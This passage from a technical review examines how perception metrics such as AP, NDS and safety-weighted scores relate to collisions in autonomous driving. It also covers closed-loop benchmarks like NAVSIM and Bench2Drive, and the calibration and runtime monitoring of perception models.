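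| Averaging over classes | Object type | If pedestrian AP falls from 0.8 to 0.4, nuScenes mAP falls by 0.04 and NDS by 0.02 |
| Pooling frames | Duration of a miss | Ten people missed for one frame each count as much as one person missed for ten frames |

The parked car example comes from *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026). Distance is the easiest of these losses to correct. Waymo's benchmark reports separate results for objects within 30 metres, between 30 and 50 metres, and beyond 50 metres. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) tests versions of AP and NDS that weight each object by the inverse of its distance, so an object at 5 metres counts ten times as much as one at 50.

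Average precision (AP) also leaves out the detection threshold, though this is less obvious. Suppose detector X has perfect precision up to 60% recall but never finds the other 40% of objects, however low the threshold. Detector Y has 60% precision at every level of recall up to 100%. Both have an AP of 0.6, but only Y can find every object, provided the robot tolerates two false alarms for every three real detections. A safety claim therefore needs to state the recall at the threshold the robot will use. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) criticizes most research on detection in bad weather for reporting AP or mAP without stating the threshold.

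### Misses per frame and per encounter

A detector with 95% recall finds people in 95% of the frames in which they appear, whether its misses are independent or concentrated on the same people. If they are independent, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If the detector misses the same people in every frame, it never detects the person in 5% of encounters.

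Real detectors fall somewhere in between, and even modest correlation greatly increases the chance of consecutive misses. If a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next 50% likely, the probability of five in a row is 0.3%, ten thousand times what it would be if misses were independent.

*Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies brief misses, in which a detector loses an object for a single frame and finds it again in the next. Most robots can cope with these because a tracker, which stores recent detections, fills the gap. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. Fourteen misses in a row would practically never happen if each were independent and had a 5% probability, but they could easily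 happen if the detector does not recognise that type of car.

Long misses do appear in benchmark data. In one Argoverse 2 recording, Kaul and colleagues found a vehicle almost directly ahead that had no matching detection for about 16 seconds. Some of these misses may be less serious than they look, because the matching rule allows an error of up to 2 metres, so a detection 2.1 metres off counts as a miss.

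Measuring recall per encounter requires a rule for when an encounter has failed. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), a study of detection errors caused by faulty chips, treats an error as persistent if it affects at least 10 of 15 frames. At 30 frames a second, 15 frames last half a second, roughly the time a vehicle has to react. A slower robot could use a longer window. The labels must also be frequent enough. nuScenes has only two labelled frames a second, so a half-second window contains just one or two labelled frames.

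### Weak subgroups

Averaging over classes gives trucks as much weight as cars even when cars are far more common, but it doesn't give extra weight to rare groups within a class. If wheelchair users make up 2% of the pedestrians in a test set with ten classes, and the detector misses all of them, pedestrian AP falls by about two points at most, mAP by 0.2 and NDS by 0.1, which few readers of a results table would notice.

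Even the protection for rare classes fails if people look only at the mean. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime images and tested them in other conditions. These are the AP scores, at an IoU limit of 0.5, for YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five in clear weather:

| Condition | Mean | Car | Person | Bus | Truck |
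|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Fog | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Rain | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Snow | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Night | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The mean score rises slightly in fog, although the score for people falls by 10%. The rise comes mostly from buses, and the fog images contain only 23 of them.

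The 91% drop in the truck score at night also rests on very little data. The detector found 5 of 22 trucks. If all 22 are different trucks, a 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 8% to 45%, and repeated trucks would make it wider. Splitting a test set into subgroups reveals weaknesses, but each subgroup needs enough examples for a reliable score.

### Scores under distribution shift

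YOLO11m's score falls by more than half from clear weather to night, and the other four detectors' scores fall by 50% to 63%. YOLO11m's recall for people drops from 0.55 by day to 0.36 at night, but its precision barely changes (0.75 to 0.74), so a developer who monitored only false alarms would see almost no difference.

These figures show what can happen in conditions that the developers did not anticipate. They do not predict how a commercial driverless car would perform, since its developers would include night images in the training data. The clear and adverse images also come from different datasets, so weather may not explain the whole drop. However, the steady mean in fog suggests that the change of dataset alone has little effect.

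Mahin and colleagues also rank the detectors by the average share of the clear-weather score that each retains in the other conditions. Faster R-CNN, an older design, comes first with 80%, against 75% for YOLO11m. But YOLO11m has the higher average score in bad conditions, 0.51 against 0.45. A detector can therefore look safer on this measure of relative robustness simply because it scored lower in clear weather.

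A fixed confidence threshold does not carry over to new conditions either. Taylor and colleagues set the threshold of a standard detector, without retraining it, so that it would miss at most 20% of objects on clear days. At night, the detector missed 28% to 36% with the same threshold. Lowering the threshold to get back to 20% produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, depending on the conditions. A robot could not brake for that many, so adjusting the threshold alone cannot make this detector safe at night.

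*SULAND v2* (2026) found the same pattern in detectors that find surface landmines from ground robots and drones. Every detector scored lower on data from unfamiliar conditions, and the one that held up best fell from 0.880 to 0.799. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), the organisers' report on a 2025 robot perception competition, found that accuracy dropped noticeably when sensors degraded, when cameras moved to new positions, or when a model moved to a different kind of robot. The organisers regard handling several such changes at once as a major unsolved problem. A robot working outdoors is likely to face such combinations.

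### Weighting errors by direction

Several research groups have tried to put the lost information back into the score. The simplest approach gives each object B a criticality κ(B). *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) defines a safety-weighted recall:

R_S = Σ_found κ′(B) / [Σ_found κ(B) + Σ_missed κ(B)]

Here κ uses the object's true position and motion, and κ′ uses the detector's estimate of them. If a detector finds nine objects with a criticality of 0.1 and misses one with a criticality of 1, its ordinary recall is 90% but its safety-weighted recall is 47%.

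Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, concentrate on where the detector places the box. Their Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC) require the predicted box P to cover the true box G as seen from the vehicle, and to be no farther away. USC is the product of two terms:

USC = IoGT × ADR

IoGT = area(P ∩ G) / area(G), in the camera's view

ADR = [Π min(1, d_G / d_P)]^(1/3)

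The product in ADR covers the object's nearest point and its visible left and right corners, and d is each point's distance from the vehicle. The paper prints "max" instead of "min" in this formula, but only "min" fits the paper's statement that ADR reaches 1 when no point of the prediction is too far away. If all three points of a truck are 10 metres away, ADR is 0.91 when the detector puts them at 11 metres and 1 when it puts them at 9.

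A huge box touching the bumper would also get a perfect USC, and USC covers only the objects that the detector found. Liao and colleagues therefore average it over objects and classes (mAUSC) and combine it with the standard score:

NDS-USC = ½ (NDS + mAUSC)

Their other measure, ego-centric IoU (EC-IoU), gives more weight to the parts of the object nearest the vehicle. A point at distance ρ has the weight

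ω = (ρ_centre / ρ)^α

where ρ_centre is the distance to the object's centre. Writing A_ω for the area weighted in this way,

EC-IoU = A_ω(P ∩ G) / [A_ω(G) + area(P) − area(P ∩ G)]

If a 4.5-metre car is centred 10 metres ahead and its width is ignored, the EC-IoU with α = 2 is 0.84 for a prediction half a metre too near and 0.76 for one that is half a metre too far. The two predictions have the same ordinary IoU.

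This difference can change which system looks better. Liao and colleagues compared a car's own laser scanner with a system that adds roadside scanners. The roadside scanners raised ordinary mAP, computed for the objects visible from the car, by 10.5 points, from 57.0 to 67.5. When they matched boxes by EC-IoU instead, the gain shrank to 0.7 points, because the combined system tended to place objects slightly too far from the car.

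### Weighting errors by the likely injury

The comprehensive safety metric adds speed, object type and delay. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, describe it, but the work is older than that date suggests: they first presented it at a conference in 2020, and the detectors they tested belong to that period. The overall score is

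S = w_D S_D + w_T S_T

S_D = ½ (MODA + MODP)

where MODA is 1 minus the ratio of misses and false alarms to real objects, MODP is the average IoU of the matched boxes, and S_T is a similar score for tracking. Three factors then reduce the score: one for poor coverage of nearby objects, one for slow detection and one for collisions that a miss could cause. The collision factor applies when a missed object is within the vehicle's safe stopping distance. It is 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a probable death.

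Volk and colleagues increased the speeds in one KITTI scene to create a collision. A detector finds five of the scene's nine objects and raises no false alarms, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 56%. The safety score is 0 because one of the missed objects is a cyclist in the vehicle's path.

They also tested neural-network detectors in simulated scenes, with these results for two of them:

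| | YOLOv3, motorway | YOLOv3, rural road | RRC, motorway | RRC, rural road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| mAP | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Safety score | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.79 |

On the motorway, YOLOv3 had a precision of 0.82 but a safety score of only 0.14. Its recall and mAP were also very low, so the problem was visible without a new metric. The RRC results are more informative. RRC found only 4% of the objects on the motorway but still got a higher safety score than YOLOv3, which Volk and colleagues attribute to its finding more of the objects that mattered. On the rural road, RRC's safety score was 0.79, which their scale labels "very good", but that scene contains only two objects, one of them too far away to matter.

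The same group at the University of Tübingen later developed EPSM, which scores lane detection as well. An object's criticality C rises as the time to collision (TTC, in seconds) shrinks:

C = 1 / (1 + e^(3(TTC − 2.5)))

Further terms cover near misses and vehicles approaching from behind, and a pedestrian within about 5 metres always has a criticality of 1. The severity I, also between 0 and 1, comes from statistical models of real accidents, which use impact speed and, for pedestrians, age. A missed object has the weight w = C × I, and a detected one should contribute nothing. The object score is

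S_obj = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) / (16C₀ + 4C₁ + C₂ + …)

with the worst miss in position 0. A power mean combines this with a lane score:

S = 1 − {[(1 − S_obj)⁵ + (1 − S_lane)⁵] / 2}^(1/5)

A perfect lane score and an object score of 0 give 0.13, whereas a simple average would give 0.5. The last step adjusts the result based on whether a missed object is in the lane the vehicle has identified as its own.

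Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on accident scenes generated in a driving simulator, using statistical models in place of real detectors. In one scene, a car approaches an intersection from the left and the detector misses it. Over 28 frames, the object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 while F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93. The example is convincing, but they chose it to show this difference, and they acknowledge that the ordinary and safety-weighted scores agree in most scenarios.

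### Measuring the braking an error would require

Kaul and colleagues express each error in physical units. If the vehicle is closing at speed Δv on an object at distance R and needs time t to react, the constant braking required to avoid a collision is

a = Δv² / [2(R − Δv t)]

for an object moving at constant speed. For a missed object, their maximum deceleration rate (MDR) is the highest value of a during the miss, with an allowance for the object's own acceleration. For a phantom object, false speed reduction (FSR) is the average of a multiplied by the duration, which gives the speed lost to needless braking. Lateral evasion acceleration (LEA) is the steering equivalent, 2|Δy| / T², where Δy is the sideways distance the vehicle must move and T the time available.

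A vehicle travelling at 14 metres per second with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds must brake at 3.8 metres per second squared to avoid hitting a stationary car that it detects 30 metres ahead. If it misses the car until it is 20 metres away, it must brake at 6.2 metres per second squared, which is emergency braking.

When these measures were applied to three perception systems on two datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds for a critical error. The measures also separate phantom tracks from missed objects, which precision and mAP don't clearly distinguish. For cars in nuScenes, BEVFusion produced about a tenth as many phantom tracks as the older AB3DMOT (3,440 against 36,239). But it missed more real cars (3,865 against 3,252), and more of those misses were critical (919 against 696). Both systems used the same confidence threshold, so a different threshold might change the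 comparison.

### Who chooses the weights

In nearly every case the researchers who propose a metric also choose its weights, and the evidence behind the choice varies a lot.

| Metric | Main choices | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-weighted recall | Limits on distance and time | Left to the user |
| NDS-USC | Equal weight for NDS and mAUSC | Researchers' choice, with a check against simulated collisions |
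| EC-IoU | α of 2 or 4 | Researchers tried both |
| Comprehensive safety metric | Collision factors of 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0 | Researchers' judgement and roughly even steps |
| EPSM | Ratio 16:4:1, power of 5 | Researchers' choice and tuning, with injury models from accident data |
| MDR and FSR | Critical above 4 m/s² and 2.5 m/s | Published braking scales and a consumer crash-test criterion |

The injury models and braking scales are the best supported, because other people can check them against accidents and vehicles. But a metric can still use them in arbitrary ways. EPSM's top severity band includes only collisions at least 50% likely to kill the pedestrian, so a collision with a 49% chance of death falls into the band below. The verbal ratings are also arbitrary, since the comprehensive safety metric labels a score between 0.4 and 0.6 "good" while EPSM labels the same range "bad".

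The filter that selects which objects to score can matter more than the weights given to them. Kaul and colleagues first select the objects that could reach the vehicle within five seconds, whatever lane they are in. About 90% of the missed cars counted as critical in nuScenes were off the vehicle's path, typically by more than 20 metres. A stricter filter, which follows a single predicted path for each vehicle, reduced the critical misses from 2,946 to 47, but it can overlook collisions that begin with a change of course. Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for finding errors worth investigating and advise against using them for safety certification.

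Taylor and colleagues propose that the user specify λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. The robot then acts on any detection with at least a 1/(1 + λ) probability of being real. If λ is 19, for example, that threshold is 5%. The method depends on accurate probabilities and is still in development.

For a particular robot, engineers can replace many of these choices with measurements. If a warehouse vehicle travels at 2 metres per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 3 metres to stop. Engineers could then report the share of encounters in which the detector had not found a stationary person by the time the vehicle was 3 metres away. Others could check the 3-metre threshold by testing the vehicle's brakes.

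## Experiments on whether offline scores predict collisions

Detection scores would be useful safety evidence if detectors with better scores also caused fewer collisions. Researchers test this by running the same driving system in a simulator with different models and comparing each model's offline score with its collisions. The main studies concern cars, and they do not test whether the simulator's physics and traffic are realistic.

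### Detectors in a simulated car

Schreier, Renz and colleagues made the first such comparison for object detectors in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They trained eight detector designs on laser scans and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, which gave them 16 models of varying quality. They tested each model in a simulated car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The model placed boxes around the objects it detected, a tracker linked the boxes over time, a learned planner called PlanT chose a path, and a controller steered. Only the detector changed between runs. With each model, the car drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km in heavy traffic, and the researchers calculated the model's offline scores from recordings of the same drives.

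In *USC*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test of their own metric, but their detectors fed an automatic emergency brake instead of a full planner.

Both studies report Pearson's correlation coefficient. Its absolute value ranges from 0, when two quantities have no linear relationship, to 1, when the data points lie exactly on a line. Its square is the share of the variation in collisions that a straight-line fit accounts for.

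| Offline score | Correlation with collisions, Schreier and colleagues | Correlation with collisions, Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| mAP weighted by inverse distance | 0.955 | |
| mAP weighted by heading accuracy | 0.894 | |
| NDS | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| mAUSC | | 0.814 |
| NDS-USC | | 0.925 |

By these figures, mAP accounts for 82% of the variation in collisions in the first study and 49% in the second. Weighting mAP by distance raises the 82% to 91%, probably because many collisions involve an object directly ahead that the detector missed.

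Correlations this high would let developers save a lot of time by scoring models offline instead of driving them. Schreier and colleagues took about four minutes per model to compute the offline scores, whereas driving the 36 routes took three days on one graphics card. But agreement was more likely in their design because they computed the offline scores on the same scenes in which the collisions happened. The correlation would probably be weaker for a detector scored on recordings from one city and driven in another.

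### Possible reasons for the disagreement over mAP

Chance could explain part of the gap between 0.903 and 0.699. If the 16 detectors were independent, a standard 95% interval around 0.903 would run from 0.74 to 0.97, which just excludes 0.699. However, the detectors come in eight pairs, and the two in each pair share a design. If each pair counts as one detector, the interval starts at 0.55 and includes 0.699.

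Including half-trained detectors in an experiment widens the range of quality, which usually raises the correlation between offline scores and collisions. A score can separate poor detectors from good ones and still be little help in choosing between two good ones, which is the choice a developer normally faces.

The experiments also differ in how the car uses the detected boxes. An emergency brake reacts to the distance of the object ahead, so it brakes late when the detector places a truck too far away. NDS-USC penalises this error. A full planner also uses the vehicles to the side and behind, which mAP also counts. In Schreier and colleagues' system, the planner received only objects that the tracker had followed for four consecutive frames, so brief false alarms never reached it.

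The two teams may also have defined mAP differently. Schreier and colleagues required an overlap (IoU) of 0.7, while Liao and colleagues built their metric on nuScenes scores, which are calculated by matching boxes by the distance between their centres. This difference probably matters less, because when Schreier and colleagues replaced the overlap rule with a 1-metre limit on centre distance, the agreement with overall driving performance rose only from 0.80 to 0.82.

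Finally, Schreier and colleagues counted collisions without dividing by distance driven. A car that brakes for objects that aren't there and never finishes its route drives fewer kilometres, so it has fewer chances to hit anything. They observe that distance weighting favours such defensive cars, so part of the 0.955 may reflect shorter drives.

If the emergency brake is the cause, engineers cannot assume that a correlation found on one machine holds on another, and a warehouse vehicle with its own braking logic would need its own experiment. The result favoring NDS-USC also needs independent replication, because the team that proposed the metric ran the test.

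### Scoring a detector by its effect on the plan

If an error's importance depends on how it affects the planner's output, one could measure that effect directly. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) trained a neural network to predict where a car will go next from a map and the bounding boxes of nearby objects. The network outputs a probability for each 0.3-metre square of road at quarter-second steps over the next four seconds.

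The researchers run this network twice on each scene, first with the true boxes and then with the detector's boxes. If P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the two runs assign to square x, the difference at one time step is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

D = Σ P(x) ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

and the sum over the time steps is the planning KL-divergence (PKL). It is zero for a perfect detector.

A simplified example of PKL has two possible outcomes, braking and continuing. Given the true boxes, the network assigns braking a probability of 90%. When one detector misses the car ahead, that probability falls to 10%, so D is 1.76. When another detector misses a parked car two lanes away, it falls only to 85%, so D is 0.01.

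When Philion and colleagues deleted five cars from each scene, planning KL-divergence (PKL) rose more if the deleted cars were close or fast, while the nuScenes detection score (NDS) stayed about the same. The worst PKL they found for a leading detector came from a phantom object that made the truck ahead appear to be reversing, but several phantom pedestrians on a pavement barely affected the detector's score when the car was waiting at a light.

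To validate PKL, they created pairs of flawed detections that PKL and NDS ranked in opposite order of danger, and asked online workers which of each pair was more dangerous. Across 730 responses on 75 scenes, the workers' choices matched PKL's ranking 79% of the time. This supports PKL as a description of what people find dangerous, though some comments suggested that workers had misunderstood the task, and the study did not measure collisions.

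Schreier and colleagues did measure collisions, and compared them with a simpler planner-centric score. They fed PlanT the true boxes and then the detected ones, and measured the distance between the two planned paths. The average distance had a correlation of 0.770 with collisions, and the distance between the paths' end points had a correlation of 0.653. Both are well below the 0.903 for mAP. This is surprising, because PlanT was also the planner driving the car. They conclude that developers should not rely on planner-centric scores alone.

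The result counts against path distance more than against the whole idea, since the study did not test PKL. But both metrics measure how much the plan changes and ignore whether the change is dangerous, which could explain the result. In the two-outcome example, suppose the road is clear and the true probability of braking is 10%. If a phantom detection raises it to 90%, D is again 1.76, so the needless stop gets the same score as driving into the car ahead.

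Planner-centric scores also depend on the planner. The position that Philion and colleagues' network predicted as most likely was on average 1.27 metres from the car's actual position, and their method assumes that other road users do not react during the four seconds. A detector could miss an important object and still get a good score if the planner fails to take that object into account.

### Distance from the human driver's path

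Developers of planners have long used a similar distance as their main offline score. They show the planner a recorded scene and compare its planned path with the one the human driver took. The average displacement error is the mean distance between the two paths over the next few seconds, and the final displacement error is the distance at the end of that period.

Displacement error measures how far a planner's path is from the human driver's, so it can rank a plan that crashes above one that stops safely. Suppose a driver travelling at 10 metres per second moves half a metre to the left to pass a parked van. A planner that goes straight on and clips the van has an error of at most 0.5 metres. A planner that brakes at 4 metres per second squared and stops short of the van is 27.5 metres behind the human after four seconds.

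An open-loop test also hides small errors that accumulate, because each new scene starts from the human's position. A planner that drifts 10 centimetres to the right every second has an error of 30 centimetres after three seconds. In a closed-loop test, the car continues from its own position, so if it starts with half a metre to spare on that side, it leaves its lane after five seconds.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), using nuPlan, a large benchmark built from recorded city driving. A rule-based planner more than twenty years old beat every leading learned planner in closed-loop simulation. Scores that *Hybrid Imitation-Learning Motion Planner for Urban Driving* (2024) reports on the same benchmark, each out of 100, show the reversal:

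| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, other cars replay their recorded paths | Closed loop, other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 82 | 57 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed (chooses among sampled paths) | 42 | 93 | 92 |

The planner that imitated human drivers least accurately drove best. Entries to a public nuPlan competition showed a milder version of this pattern. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that most did well in the open-loop part and much worse in the closed-loop parts.

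A planner can get a good open-loop score without any information about the road. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a small network whose only inputs were the car's own speed and acceleration matched the best published results on nuScenes. This is mostly because of the data. *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 75% of nuScenes is simple straight driving, where continuing as before is a good forecast of what the human did.

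Guo and colleagues also list results for AD-MLP, a planner of this kind that bypasses perception, on Bench2Drive. This benchmark has 220 short CARLA routes that each contain a dangerous situation, and AD-MLP completed none of them successfully. Its displacement error was 3.64 metres, compared with 0.62 to 1.96 metres for the other planners, so an open-loop test on harder recordings does identify a planner that doesn't use perception.

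Among planners that use sensor input, displacement error is of little use for predicting driving performance on Bench2Drive. The iPad planner had a larger error than the earlier UniAD (0.97 metres against 0.73) but a higher Driving Score, CARLA's overall mark out of 100 (65 against 46). Across seven planners, Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and Driving Score, which is indistinguishable from zero in so small a sample. The seven rows they print give an even weaker correlation of −0.14.

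Evidence on other driving tasks is more mixed. One study of a lane-keeping model, reviewed by Schreier and colleagues, concluded that offline results were useless for safety testing, but a replication with better methods found a closer relationship. *Closing the Loop* (2025) raises similar doubts about offline scores for models that predict the movements of other road users. For complete driving systems, the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats displacement error alone as limited evidence of safe driving.

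### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, replaces displacement with rules about good driving. The planner receives a recorded scene and produces one four-second path. Software then simulates the car following that path while everyone else moves as they did in the recording. The composite score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP) / 12

where NC is the score for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, DAC the score for staying on the drivable area, TTC the score for keeping a safe time to collision, C comfort and EP progress along the route. A collision or a departure from the road can reduce the score for a scene to zero.

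Wang and colleagues searched published results for planners with scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, and found eight with complete data:

| Planner | NC | EP | PDMS | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 97.8 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
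| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation with the Driving Score is 0.90 for the composite, 0.83 for progress, 0.71 for staying on the drivable area, 0.59 for time to collision and 0.45 for avoiding collisions. The composite is clearly a better guide to the Driving Score than displacement error is. It is less helpful among strong planners, since the correlation falls to 0.60 for the five with the highest composite scores.

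Eight planners are too few to show that avoiding collisions hardly matters for driving well. The correlation of 0.45 has a rough 95% interval of −0.37 to 0.88, and removing SafeDrive alone raises it to 0.67. The same model's Driving Score can also vary by about 5 points between runs.

The outlier, SafeDrive, has the best collision score of the eight planners but only the fifth-best Driving Score. Wang and colleagues blame excessive caution, which leads to slow-driving penalties and timeouts in the closed-loop test. Their own data cast doubt on this explanation, because SafeDrive made more progress in NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, which both have higher Driving Scores. The version of Bench2Drive used for these planners also reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. Other possible causes are the reactions of other road users, which NAVSIM leaves out, and small deviations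 that grow over a whole route.

The eight planners also differ in sensors, network size and training data, which may obscure the relationship between offline scores and collisions. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo report in which closed-loop failures fell predictably as open-loop error fell within one family of models, but the relationship did not hold between families. Offline scores may therefore be more useful for comparing successive versions of one planner than for comparing products from different companies.

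### What the Driving Score rewards

All of these planner correlations depend on the Driving Score as the measure of success. For n routes it is

DS = (1/n) Σ RCᵢ × Πⱼ pᵢⱼ

where RCᵢ is the percentage of route i that the car completed and each pᵢⱼ is a penalty factor for one infraction on that route. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. In CARLA's own version of the rules, driving too slowly also costs a factor of 0.70 each time. For a single route, this gives:

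| What the car does | Driving Score |
|---|---|
| Completes the route without an infraction | 100 |
| Completes the route and hits a vehicle | 60 |
| Completes the route and hits a pedestrian | 50 |
| Stops safely halfway and touches nobody | 50 |
| Completes the route without a collision, with two slow-driving penalties | 49 |

A car that hits a pedestrian and continues to its destination gets the same score as one that stops halfway without harming anyone. A delivery company may consider both trips failures, but only the first counts against a safety claim. The score also depends on which benchmark's rules are used, with Hydra-NeXt scoring 65.9 under CARLA's and 73.9 under Bench2Drive's.

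Progress predicts the Driving Score well, which is unsurprising because route completion multiplies everything else in the score. Wang and colleagues tried simpler formulas and found that DAC × EP, which leaves out collisions, has the same rank correlation with the Driving Score (0.90) as the full composite. An offline score can therefore predict the Driving Score very well without measuring collisions.

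The detector experiment by Schreier and colleagues recorded both collisions and the Driving Score, and it shows the same split. Weighting mAP by distance strengthened its correlation with the collision count but weakened its correlation with the Driving Score. NDS and mAP predicted collisions almost equally well (0.907 and 0.903), but NDS predicted the Driving Score better (0.852 against 0.805). A developer who wants evidence about harm should ask for the correlation with collisions, preferably per kilometre and separated by severity.

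### Rankings and failure rates

Even a metric that correlated perfectly with collisions would only rank the models, and the top-ranked model could still be dangerous. If every detector in the CARLA experiment had hit ten times as many cars, the correlations would be the same. SparseDriveV2 has the highest Driving Score of Wang and colleagues' eight planners, but it completed only 70% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction.

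A line fitted to the results could predict the number of collisions from a score, but only for the same planner and traffic, and only within the range of scores tested. A robot fit for public use would have far fewer collisions than any model in these experiments, so the prediction would have to extend well beyond the data. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the field still has not agreed on what score a detector must reach before deployment.

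The experiments are also too short to establish a low collision rate directly. Each detector in the CARLA study drove about 54 km. If a detector had no collisions over that distance, the rule of three would give 95% confidence only that it collides less than about once every 18 km in that simulated traffic.

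## Tests of confidence scores and runtime monitors

An imperfect model is less dangerous if the robot slows down or stops whenever the model is likely to be wrong. The signal to do so can come from the model's confidence score or from a runtime monitor, a component that checks a learned model in operation and triggers a safe response when it detects a likely error. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) sorted monitors into three families in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*. Some compare the current situation with past successes and failures, some check for inconsistencies between frames or sensors, and some use estimates of the model's uncertainty.

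### Calibration of confidence scores

A confidence score is calibrated if about 80% of the outputs with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort the outputs into bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and N the total. In an invented example, a warehouse vehicle's model classifies 10,000 frames as showing a clear aisle:

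| Confidence that the aisle is clear | Frames | Average confidence | Share actually clear | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 500 | 60% | 64% | 4 points |
| 70–90% | 1,500 | 80% | 82% | 2 points |
| 90–100% | 8,000 | 98% | 97.5% | 0.5 points |

The ECE is low, at 0.9 percentage points, but the model could still be badly overconfident in some places. Suppose 160 of the 8,000 frames in the last row come from a dim loading bay, and something blocks the way in 80 of them. In those 160 frames, the model is about 98% confident but only 50% right. The ECE stays low because the model is right in 98.5% of the other 7,840 frames. A vehicle that drives at full speed whenever confidence exceeds 90% would also do so in the loading bay.

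A low ECE also does not show whether the score separates safe frames from dangerous ones. If 99% of frames show a clear aisle, a model that for every frame outputs 99% confidence that the aisle is clear has an ECE of zero and never gives a warning.

The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), partly addresses this because it also penalises uninformative probabilities. But its scale depends on how common the class is. Fraunhofer IKS reports a Brier score of 0.004 for its construction signs and interprets it as very good calibration. If such signs appeared in 0.4% of images, a model that gave every image a probability of 0.4% would get the same score.

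Distribution shift can also undo calibration. In *ELLIPSE*, Dong, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained a model to guide a four-legged robot up stairs. The model predicts points along the path, each with a region that should contain the true point. The regions were about the right size on the training staircases but mostly too small on new ones.

### Scores for monitors

Most monitors give each input a suspicion score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the AUROC is the area under it. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because a robot runs at one threshold, researchers often also report the false-alarm rate at a fixed recall, usually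 95%.

Both numbers depend heavily on which bad inputs the testers choose. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) built a system that predicts a person's movements from camera images so that a robot arm can stop in time. One monitor checks the images and another the sequence of body positions. The image monitor reached an AUROC of 0.9976 at telling the human recordings from a dataset of tigers, and the motion monitor reached 0.9858 at recognising movements whose frames were in shuffled order. Filtering out the inputs that the monitors flagged removed two of the system's 436 prediction failures on ordinary recordings of people.

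### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

The monitors removed so few failures because they detect unfamiliar inputs, and most of the failures occurred on inputs that looked familiar. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how far detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from detecting failures. They tested two network designs on three image collections, each paired with nine sets of unfamiliar images, and simulated a monitor that identifies unfamiliar images without error.

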